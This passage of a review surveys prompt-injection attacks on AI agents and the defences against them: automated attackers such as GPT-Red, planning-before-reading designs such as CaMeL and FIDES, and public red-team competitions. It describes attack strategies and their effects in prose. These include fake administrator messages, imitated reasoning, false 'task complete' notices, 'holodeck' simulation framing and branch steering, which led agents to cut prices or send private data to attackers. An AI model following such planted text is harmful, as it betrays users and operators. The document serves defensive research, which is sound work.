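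The resignation-letter attack led to one such update. Other attacks that the tool found took tens or hundreds of steps to unfold, and some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI's account shows that the cycle can find and repair a serious weakness, but it gives no attack success rates from before and after the update, so it is unclear how much safer Atlas became.

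### How GPT-Red learned to attack

Seven months later, OpenAI published figures for a much larger automated attacker. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain how they built it and used it to train GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI, their employer, made both the attacker and the defended model and ran the tests.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned by self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train at the same time. In each round, software picks a task, such as a web search or a coding job, a model to act as the defender, and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, usually the result of a single tool call. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as posting a secret key to an outside website. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes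 something a real attacker could not control. The software then inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.

The attacker earns a reward if its attack is valid and achieves the goal. The defender earns one only if it both resists the attack and finishes the user's task. If resisting alone earned the reward, the defender could learn to give up whenever a web page looked suspicious.

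Once the defenders can resist a strategy, it stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another. In a smaller trial of the method, the attack success rate repeatedly rose as the attacker discovered a new strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist it. Models trained against this kind of attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against an attacker that never learned.

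Wallace and colleagues first tried self-play with a single defender, but the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They got more varied attacks by using many defenders with different strengths. In one run, an attacker faced nine models and learned to probe each for its particular weaknesses, so the attacks it found against one did not always work on the other eight.

The finished attacker broke every earlier GPT-5 model. OpenAI also tried it in a copy of a 2025 public competition, with scenarios it had not trained on. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement, reports that the attacker found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human competitors. Much of that advantage seems to come from testing and revising attacks. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write one attack without testing it, and considerably better when it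 could query the defender. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

In one test, GPT-Red attacked a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then sent the live agent a message with fake details that made it seem to come from a trusted administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. GPT-Red also got it to cancel another customer's order.

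### How robust GPT-5.6 became

Before GPT-Red was finished, OpenAI used attacks from its precursors to train each new production model since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues (the announcement gives GPT-5.3 as the first). OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red itself, and the table shows the results. All the figures are from Wallace and colleagues except the one for direct injections, which is from the announcement.

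| Test | Share of attacks GPT-5.6 resisted |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | more than 96% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition, reused | 100% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections, which try to override the developer's instructions from within the user's message | 99.95% |
| Fake reasoning, in which the planted text imitates the model's own private reasoning | 95.9% |
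| Strongest attacks, and types of task left out of training | just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |

The improvement is large. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the fake-reasoning attacks, and each new model since GPT-5.3 has done better than the last against GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios.

The last row of the table is the best guide to attacks that the developer has not foreseen. Wallace and colleagues measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also left some sets of tasks out of training, including all the advanced coding tasks. Some of the failures come from scoring errors and ambiguous cases, which prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests. Even so, the training clearly protected GPT-5.6 less well when the attacks were stronger or the tasks were unfamiliar.

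GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts in the competition's scenarios, but the share of scenarios it could eventually break may be much higher. GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so a different attacker might do better. However, OpenAI switched off the safeguards outside the model for this test, which made attacks easier. GPT-5.6's perfect score against the human attacks shows only that it resists attacks that were already several months old.

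Outside tests of OpenAI's models are less favorable. *BrowseSafe++* tested GPT-5.5 after it had been through several rounds of training on the precursors' attacks, and adapted attacks still changed the model's answer on most tasks. GPT-5.6 should do better, but a developer's own tests can evidently miss a lot.

Robustness also varied with the type of tool. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, highlights two scores from OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model). GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, scored 1.000 on prompt injections that arrived through connectors (ready-made links to services such as Gmail) and 0.910 on function calling, where outside developers supply their own tools. A model's developer can practise on Gmail repeatedly, but it will never see most of the tools its customers build.

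### More attacks or more kinds of attack

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of working attacks from a red team leads to a better defence.

He and colleagues ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had encountered, on 40 tasks from a different benchmark. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack. The most successful method against it worked on 47.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.5% for the most successful method against the other copy.

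They repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with a second way of retraining, in which the model imitates what it did on the same task without an attack. They also tested a third attack tool, which they designed to look for varied attacks. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked out of 40.

| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
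| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, yet led to a weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The evidence is thin, because the largest gap, 20 percentage points, is only eight tasks, and a gap that large would appear by chance roughly one time in ten even if the two copies were equally robust. The other gaps are only one or two tasks. He and colleagues also chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages describe known weak spots rather than typical use.

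Collecting many attacks did no harm in itself. PIPETTE's tool found the most, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and produced the best defence in every row. The experiment therefore suggests that the number of attacks is a poor measure of a red team's work, but not that developers should collect fewer.

He and colleagues think that the two older tools got stuck on a few strategies. Common ones are to announce that the user's task is complete and then set a new one, or to present the attacker's request as an item on a to-do list so that it looks like part of the job. If an attack tool is rewarded for every success, it can keep using the false announcement once that works and never try the to-do list. A model trained on thousands of versions of the announcement may then still follow a request placed in a to-do list.

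Both older tools include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that the tool could satisfy its own measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. OpenAI had described the same difficulty in earlier work on red teaming, where automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work.

PIPETTE rewards new strategies directly. A language model describes how each successful attack manipulates the agent, and software condenses the descriptions into a list of basic strategies. The attack tool then receives an extra reward of

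S × (1 − E)

where S is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and E runs from 0 to 1 according to how fully the strategies already on the list explain the attack. A reworded version of an old trick has an E close to 1 and earns almost nothing. A new trick that fails also earns nothing. The software updates the list every 25 training steps, so the tool can't go on collecting the extra reward for a trick that was new only once.

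He and colleagues used the same score to measure how well each tool's collection of strategies covered a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection stopped improving at about 0.20 and PISmith's stagnated early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This fits their explanation that low variety led to weaker defences, but a language model assigned the scores and nobody checked them against human judgements. The tools also collected different numbers of attacks in different ways, and He and colleagues don't claim that low variety was the only cause.

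*CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models learn the form of an attack. The researchers rewrote 48 standard attacks by hand, keeping the attacker's goal, the position of the planted text and the targeted tool the same. The new versions worked the goal into a plausible series of steps, so that the agent made several reasonable tool calls before doing anything harmful. The attacks' success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta SecAlign, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, a filter that checks an agent's tool calls.

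If a vendor advertises that it tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, a buyer could sensibly ask how many of them were really the same attack, as *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests (Zorz, 2026).

### Repairs that make an agent less useful

An agent that abandons every task involving an odd-looking email is hard to hijack but not very useful. Retraining can push a model in this direction. In tests by He and colleagues, the unprotected Llama model completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 25.8% after retraining on PISmith's attacks with reinforcement learning and 16.5% after retraining on them with imitation. The attack success rate alone does not show this drop.

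The loss is avoidable, at least on small models. PIPETTE's full training method also teaches the model to check that each planned action serves the user's request, and gives feedback on individual words as well as the final outcome. With this method, the Llama model completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks. OpenAI also says that training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red did not affect the model's normal capabilities. Each repair still needs a second round of testing on ordinary work, which adds to upkeep.

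### When one side stops improving

Yang and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on why red teaming and retraining have to continue. They let an attacker and a defender improve in turn for ten rounds, using small open models as defenders. The attack success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%. They then repeated the experiment with one side frozen.

With a fixed set of attacks, success fell faster, from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds, then levelled off because the defender had little left to learn. In the final comparison of defences, however, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against the model trained on fixed attacks and 4.2% against the one trained against an improving attacker. When the defender was frozen, the attack success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, so a defence that nobody updates can become much less effective.

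In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training on a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 1,187 cases in which the attacker could revise its text during the task. Attacks succeeded in 41.3% of cases before training. Training on fixed attacks lowered the success rate to between 31.0% and 39.8%, depending on the algorithm, and training against an improving attacker lowered it to 25.8%.

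A further step reduced the attack success rate to 0.2%. Zhang and colleagues used the attackers from earlier rounds against two stronger models, kept the cases in which those models both resisted the attack and finished the task, and trained the small model to imitate them. Imitating good examples therefore helped more than the contest between attacker and defender. The contest still helped, because the same step with fixed attacks and a model that had not been through the contest left a success rate of 15.0%.

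The 0.2% depends heavily on the attacker. Four attackers saved from earlier in training, with two tries each, together broke 5.0% of the cases. On another benchmark, where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, the success rate was 14.1%, down from 37.4% before training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker was built on the same model as the defender, and that a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses theirs missed. PIPETTE's results have a similar limit. On the three models tested this way, attackers with about 250 tries per task broke 0% to 10% of the 40 hard tasks, but a model with only four billion parameters wrote those attacks.

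### The attacker needs upkeep too

All these teams found that a cycle of attack and retraining produces a measurable gain, but each was testing its own method and so had an interest in finding one. OpenAI's results matter most for deployed products and are the hardest for outsiders to check. The university results are easier to reproduce but concern much smaller models.

Despite the gain, a developer still has to run the next cycle, because the attack tool also goes out of date. In OpenAI's self-play runs, early versions of the attacker did poorly against later defenders, so a developer that kept using an old attacker would learn almost nothing from its excellent scores. Real attackers also get access to better models. In Google DeepMind's tests, unchanged defenders were less resistant to a stronger attacking model.

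The attacker therefore has to be rebuilt periodically from a stronger model, which for GPT-Red took about as much computing as a major training run. New models arrive quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, ten weeks after the card for GPT-5.6. A new model can also bring problems that training against planted text does not address. NeuralTrust notes that GPT-5.6 Sol acted without users' authorisation more often than GPT-5.5 did, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low.

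Researchers disagree about whether the cycle will become easier or harder to run. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to give the next attacker better practice. He and colleagues ran only one round, partly because they feared that their hardened models would leave a new attacker with too few successes to learn from. Upkeep will shrink if every attacker runs out of successes, but if only the developer's own attacker does, someone else could still find the remaining weaknesses.

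A company that builds its agent on a commercial model usually can't retrain that model in this way, and doesn't need to, because the model's developer does it once for all its customers. The company still has to test each new version with its own tools, which the developer has probably never seen. None of these teams followed a retrained model through months of real attacks, so it is not known how often the developer or the company must repeat the work.

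## Experiments: limiting what an agent can do

Retraining lowers the chance that a planted email will fool a model. Another approach accepts that some emails will fool it and limits what a fooled model can do. If ordinary code enforces those limits, rewording the email can't change them. A developer could then do most of the defensive work before launch, and much of the cost of upkeep would become part of the cost of building the agent.

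### CaMeL: planning before reading

An ordinary agent reads an email and then decides what to do next, so the email can influence the decision. In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, so that the one making decisions never reads what strangers wrote. Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea into a system called CaMeL in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works.

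1. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails, web pages or other outside content. It writes a short Python program containing every tool call the task might need.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. When a tool returns an email, the interpreter stores it in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. If the task involves understanding the email, the program passes the variable to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable.
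4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the operator's rules. One rule might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

A planted email can still distort the summary, but it can't add a tool call, because the planning model wrote the program before the email was opened. The email can sometimes influence which part of the program runs, and if the program takes a recipient's address from the email, the attacker can choose that address. The rules in step 5 are meant for cases like these.

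### FIDES: labelling the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design in which the planning model still chooses one step at a time. Every piece of data has two labels, one recording whether it is trusted and the other listing who may read it. Anything made from several pieces is trusted only if all of them are, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

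When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can open the variable, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. It can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the contents, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so the operator may let the planning model act on it.

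FIDES checks each proposed tool call against two kinds of rule. The first forbids actions with real consequences, such as payments, from depending on untrusted data. The second allows data to go only to people who are permitted to read it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their three latest emails and send the summary to their manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an attacker. Costa and colleagues work through a very similar task.

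The planning model calls the email tool and gets back a variable name, so it doesn't see the planted instruction. It has the quarantined model summarise the variable's contents. The quarantined model reads the instruction but can't carry it out, because it has no tool for finding or sending documents. The planning model then sends the summary to the manager. The user's request determined the action and the recipient, so the rules can allow the message even though its text is untrusted.

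If the planning model had opened the variable, the instruction might have led it to email the tax documents. The rules would then have blocked the call, because the decision depended on untrusted text and the attacker had no right to read the documents. They might also have blocked the legitimate message to the manager. In either case, neither rule prevents the manager from receiving a false or empty summary.

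### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a simpler limit that needs no special interpreter. Within a session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more, because deleting a file counts as a change even if no data leaves. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, usually by a person who approves its actions.

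Meta describes three ways to protect an email agent. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send new mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Each restriction removes something a user might want. An agent's restrictions can also change partway through a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then give up external communication before it opens internal files.

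Meta recommends following the rule until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Meta's examples are hypothetical, and it gives no figures for how many attacks the rule prevents or how many tasks agents can no longer do. The rule also doesn't cover less serious results of an attack, such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

### Attacks prevented and tasks lost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's simulated tasks, which they divided among several cooperating agents. They left out the rules in step 5. They tested each model on 949 combinations of a task and an attack.

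| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that worked without CaMeL | Attacks that worked with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |

(The task figures for Claude Fable 5 leave out 52 of the 97 tasks because the model refused them, possibly because it recognised a security test.)

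CaMeL reduces the newer models' performance much less than the older ones', probably because the newer models are better at planning without seeing the data. Most of the remaining failures occurred when the agent needed an extra step that nobody could have foreseen before reading a tool's result. However, the attacks in this test rarely work on the newer models even without CaMeL, so the table doesn't show how much CaMeL protects them. Adaptive attacks would be a better test because they still often work on GPT-5.5.

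The rules reduce task completion more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 66.7% of the runs with the rules off and 37.5% with them on. One of 240 attacks succeeded with the rules off, and none of 231 with them on. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that no sensible plan for the user's task would include, such as a payment when the user only wanted a list of transactions. Planning before reading normally stops these attacks alone. The rules matter for the other third, which a more determined attacker would presumably concentrate on.

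The detailed figures for FIDES come from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. After Costa and colleagues corrected the benchmark's scoring errors, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without rules and never against FIDES with rules. The ordinary agent completed 70% to 99% of tasks, depending on the type, while FIDES with rules completed 41% to 59%.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares CaMeL with other defences on newly generated test cases. Attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text, let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of the tasks. Many operators would choose PromptArmor on these figures, though it would probably do worse against an attacker who adapted to it, as other filters have.

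CaMeL and FIDES also use extra computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL needed 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. The operator pays for the extra computing on every task, so the expense recurs even though it involves no new work.

### Agents that use a screen

Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, which makes planning in advance much harder. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted both designs to such agents. The planning model had to write a program covering whatever might appear on the screen, including cookie banners and failed clicks. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for an AgentDojo task.

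With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the CaMeL version kept 28% of the unprotected agent's performance when given a single attempt at each task, and up to 57% when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because it sends the whole history back to the planning model at every step. If cost is proportional to tokens, a task that normally costs 10 cents would cost 19 cents with CaMeL and almost $3 with FIDES.

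An attacker can also exploit the plan's branches, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. If the plan includes closing a cookie banner, an advertisement that looks like one can get the agent to click it and open a malicious site. Planning before reading doesn't prevent this, because the agent never leaves its plan. Permission rules are also hard to write, since a click at certain coordinates might close a banner or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues tried two extra checks, one comparing the screenshot with the page's code and one using a second model, and found attacks that got past both. Protecting such an agent from branch steering would probably take the same kind of upkeep as other filters.

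### A filter that knows the secret

Ordinary code can also be very effective when its task is simple enough. In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine configurations, including one with no defence, against more than 20,000 adaptive attacks in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing.

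In one experiment, a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro had three secrets, including an access token, in its system prompt. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round, then rewrote the most successful ones for the next round. The attacker was the user, so the test was closer to a jailbreak than to an attack through a planted email.

Five of the defences looked fairly strong after 25 rounds but failed later. A filter on incoming messages lasted 39 rounds, and security instructions in the system prompt lasted 49. Repeating such instructions at the start and end of the prompt lasted longest, at 277 rounds. The two configurations that never leaked both included an output filter, which blocked any reply that repeated part of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran each of these configurations three times, for 500 rounds each time. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, though six runs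 of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000.

This task suits a filter unusually well. There are many ways to request a password, but the filter only has to recognise the password itself, and the developer can give it an exact copy. If the password changes, software can update the copy automatically.

The perfect score is weaker evidence for the filter than it seems, because the test counted almost exactly what the filter blocks. Deep and colleagues recorded a leak only when a reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name or a passage of the system prompt word for word. A reply that spelled out the password letter by letter would have passed the filter without counting as a leak. The researchers acknowledge that encoded and reworded secrets could escape both checks.

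With every defence except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. But the highest severity score was 0.1, and a complete secret would have scored at least 0.3, so none of them leaked a complete secret.

The same kind of filter would do little to protect the email agent. Sending documents to some people is legitimate, so a filter can't determine from the text alone whether sending one is harmful. It would also need labels and rules that specify who should receive the document.

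### Labels and rules for every new tool

CaMeL's planning model has to write code to handle a tool's results before it receives them, so it needs an exact description of their format. Peters-Gill and colleagues added these descriptions to every tool, which they describe as a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools. But few operators have a fixed set, and an MCP server can change its tools during a conversation.

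FIDES also needs labels for whatever each tool returns. In tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real operator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Marking too few as untrusted can let attacks through, while marking too many will make the agent fail at ordinary tasks.

Both designs assume that the tools themselves are trustworthy. The planning model reads every tool's description, so a malicious MCP server could put instructions there that neither design would treat as untrusted. Operators therefore still have to vet new tools and check updates.

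Rules also have to change with the organisation. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining what it is allowed to do there. Security teams have to verify whom the agent is acting for and keep its tasks within bounds, so they must revise the rules when people change jobs or a department starts using the agent for something new.

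This work should at least grow slowly, since each new outward channel needs only one set of labels and rules, no matter how many paths for data theft it adds.

Adding another agent can cause more trouble. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent put the resulting summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. A revised design, multi-CaMeL, passes outside data between agents separately from instructions. It stopped every attack in the benchmark but reduced the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed from 73.2% to 66.0%.

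### Exceptions and confirmations

An agent can't do some ordinary tasks without breaking the rules. If a user asks it to read a bill and pay it, the payment has to depend on an untrusted document. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planning model can mark such a document as trusted. With Qwen3.7-plus, allowing these exceptions raised the share of banking tasks the agent completed from 62.5% to 75%.

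Attacks on this agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. In both runs, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent blocked this attack when it couldn't make exceptions, but then it also couldn't pay legitimate bills from a file.

Exceptions could accumulate faster than tools, because each one allows a particular source to trigger a particular action, such as an invoice triggering a payment. An operator with six sources and five sensitive tools has 30 such combinations. Users will complain when a rule blocks their work, but probably not when an exception is too broad, so the list is likely to grow unless someone reviews it.

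The alternative is to ask the user each time. People who see many such requests may start to approve them without reading, which researchers call confirmation fatigue. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested how far labels could reduce the number of requests. An agent running on o3-mini that asked before every consequential action made about 48 requests over the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With FIDES, which asked only when an action broke a rule, the total fell to about 19. A version in which the planning model knew the rules and tried to avoid breaking them needed slightly fewer.

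That version can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of an action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once and avoid ten separate requests. But a careless click then authorises everything in the email.

Kolluri and colleagues counted requests but did not measure fatigue. They assumed that users would stop every harmful action they were asked about, so it is unclear how carefully people would review the remaining requests. Fewer interruptions should help, but if users approve half of the requests without looking, this safeguard will miss about half of the attacks that reach it.

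### Bugs in the enforcing code

CaMeL's guarantees depend on its interpreter, and Garby and colleagues found several flaws in it. In some programs, the interpreter could label a value public even though it depended on a secret. It could also treat untrusted text as trusted after a program inserted it into other text. The code that restarted a failed program ran outside the tracking system, so repeated failures could gradually reveal private information. Multi-CaMeL inherits some of these tracking gaps, although it doesn't restart failed programs.

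Garby and colleagues wrote a new interpreter and used the proof checker Lean to prove that it tracks labels correctly. The proof stays valid as attackers learn, so in this case a lot of work up front can replace years of repairs. But the proof can't show that the operator chose the right labels, and it doesn't stop the planning model from making an unwise exception.

### Which upkeep is left

These designs mainly spare developers the work of patching the agent against attacks that try to add an action to its plan. Developers no longer have to find each new wording of an attack, retrain the model on it, and repeat the process when attackers get a better model. Replacing the agent's own model also matters less for security, although the operator still has to check that the new model plans well enough to complete ordinary tasks.

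Operators spend less time studying attackers and more time on their own tools, keeping labels, result formats, rules and exceptions up to date. They can schedule most of this work. They have fewer emergencies, but they pay for extra computing and their agents complete fewer tasks.

Some of the upkeep stays much the same. Without breaking the agent's plan, an attacker can still make it produce a false summary, steer which branch of the plan it takes, or put harmful instructions in a document that the user told it to follow. Operators still need filters, model training or attentive users to guard against these attacks, and someone has to fix bugs in any enforcement code that has not been proven correct.

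How worthwhile this trade-off is depends largely on who chooses the tools. A company whose payroll agent has ten stable tools could write the labels and rules once and revise them a few times a year. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can't do that if users can connect any MCP server, because nobody will have labelled those tools in advance.

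## Public competitions: what many attackers find

In most experiments, the attacker is a single program or a small research team. A company about to open its agent to thousands of people also needs to know what happens as the number of possible attackers grows. Nobody has tested this directly, but the closest evidence comes from public competitions, in which hundreds of people try to hijack the same agents for prize money.

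### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan held the most informative competition in late 2025, with help from several AI developers, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 8,648 of 271,588 attempts against 13 models succeeded. Some of these researchers work for companies whose models were in the competition, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

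Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through an agent's task. In one, a user has asked about urgent emails and the agent has just fetched the inbox. The participant writes part of a marketing email in the inbox, trying to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent then has one turn, in which it can call several tools. Eighteen scenarios involved tool calls like these, 15 involved coding, and eight involved operating a computer through its screen.

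In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. Software checked that the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model checked that the agent's reply gave the user no sign of it. In the email scenario, the user would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline.

The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which have since been replaced. Success rates varied less by strategy than by model. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, with success rates from 1.6% for emotional appeals to 4.3% for text that imitated the model's own reasoning. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack on average, but with only 13 models this could easily be chance.

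Attacks succeeded least often against coding agents, at a rate of 2.51%, compared with 4.82% against agents making ordinary tool calls. The coding scenarios used records of real agents at work, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the models had seen more material of this kind in their safety training.

### More attempts, more successes

For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and was still rising when the competition ended. Dziemian's (2026) summary for Gray Swan's website, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, concludes that more effort always produced more successful attacks. Gray Swan sells tools for testing and monitoring agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the paper's data support it.

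Attacks can keep succeeding at a steady rate even when participants find few new weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues excluded an attack only if it exactly copied an earlier one on the same model and scenario, so a participant could change a few words and score again. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered templates that worked in many scenarios. The competition also added new scenarios in its second wave, which probably helped keep the numbers rising.

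The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that the successful attacks exploited a limited number of weaknesses. The model faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios (excluding four pilot scenarios), or about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the formula for repeated tries predicts that participants would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke 13. Participants chose their own scenarios, so some received far fewer than 324 attempts, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Anthropic would have had about 60 successful attacks to examine, and perhaps many fewer underlying weaknesses to repair.

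Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such safe areas, and participants broke it in all 37 scenarios.

### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues retried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. None of the 276 attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5, and about 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models.

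The sample of 44 is small, and participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may make attacks seem to transfer more easily. But successful attacks often failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, 50% or more of the attacks that had worked once worked again, so the 44% to 81% success rate on other models is about as high as the rate for repeating an attack on the same model.

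An operator's security therefore depends partly on what attackers learn from other companies' agents. Someone who spends weeks finding a way past the most robust model can probably use the same text against many weaker ones. Moving to a more robust model should make most old attacks useless, at least until people develop new ones, while attacks that the old model resisted might start to work if the operator moves to a weaker model to save money.

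This also affects which attacks are worth keeping for regression tests. An agent that resists a thousand attacks collected from weak models may still be vulnerable to most of the 44 that broke Opus 4.5. Those 44 are harder to obtain. Gray Swan has published 95 attacks on Qwen, chosen because they did not work on any closed model. Developers receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, and the British and American institutes receive all of the attacks.

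Attacks can also carry over from one kind of agent to another. *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, by the computing company Lambda, describes 1,433 winning attacks from a competition that the company ran with the University of California, Berkeley. In one attack, an agent that handles expenses accepted a fake approval from a vice-president. Essentially the same trick made a supply agent increase an industrial order 50-fold. If an attack works on one of a company's agents, the company should probably test it on all the others, even if they do very different jobs.

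### How much the number of attackers matters

Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the success rate of attacks on a model and the number of people who attacked it. This supports their ranking of the models, because it suggests that the weaker ones did not look weak just because more people attacked them. It is little evidence about the effect of a larger crowd, because most models had 130 to 160 attackers, too narrow a range to show what would happen with 10 or 10,000. A larger crowd would also probably increase the number of successes, not the share of attempts that succeed.

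The top 50 of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successful attacks. The number of attackers would therefore have been a poor guide to how much damage they could do.

The most reusable attacks came from even fewer people. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and they describe the top five. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. They told the agent that its surroundings were a simulation, such as a "holodeck", and gave it a fake control panel with instructions to follow. One person wrote all 63. Three other individuals each wrote all the attacks in one of the next three groups, while nine people contributed to the fifth. (The method may exaggerate this pattern, because it grouped attacks by their wording, and one person's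 attacks tend to resemble each other.)

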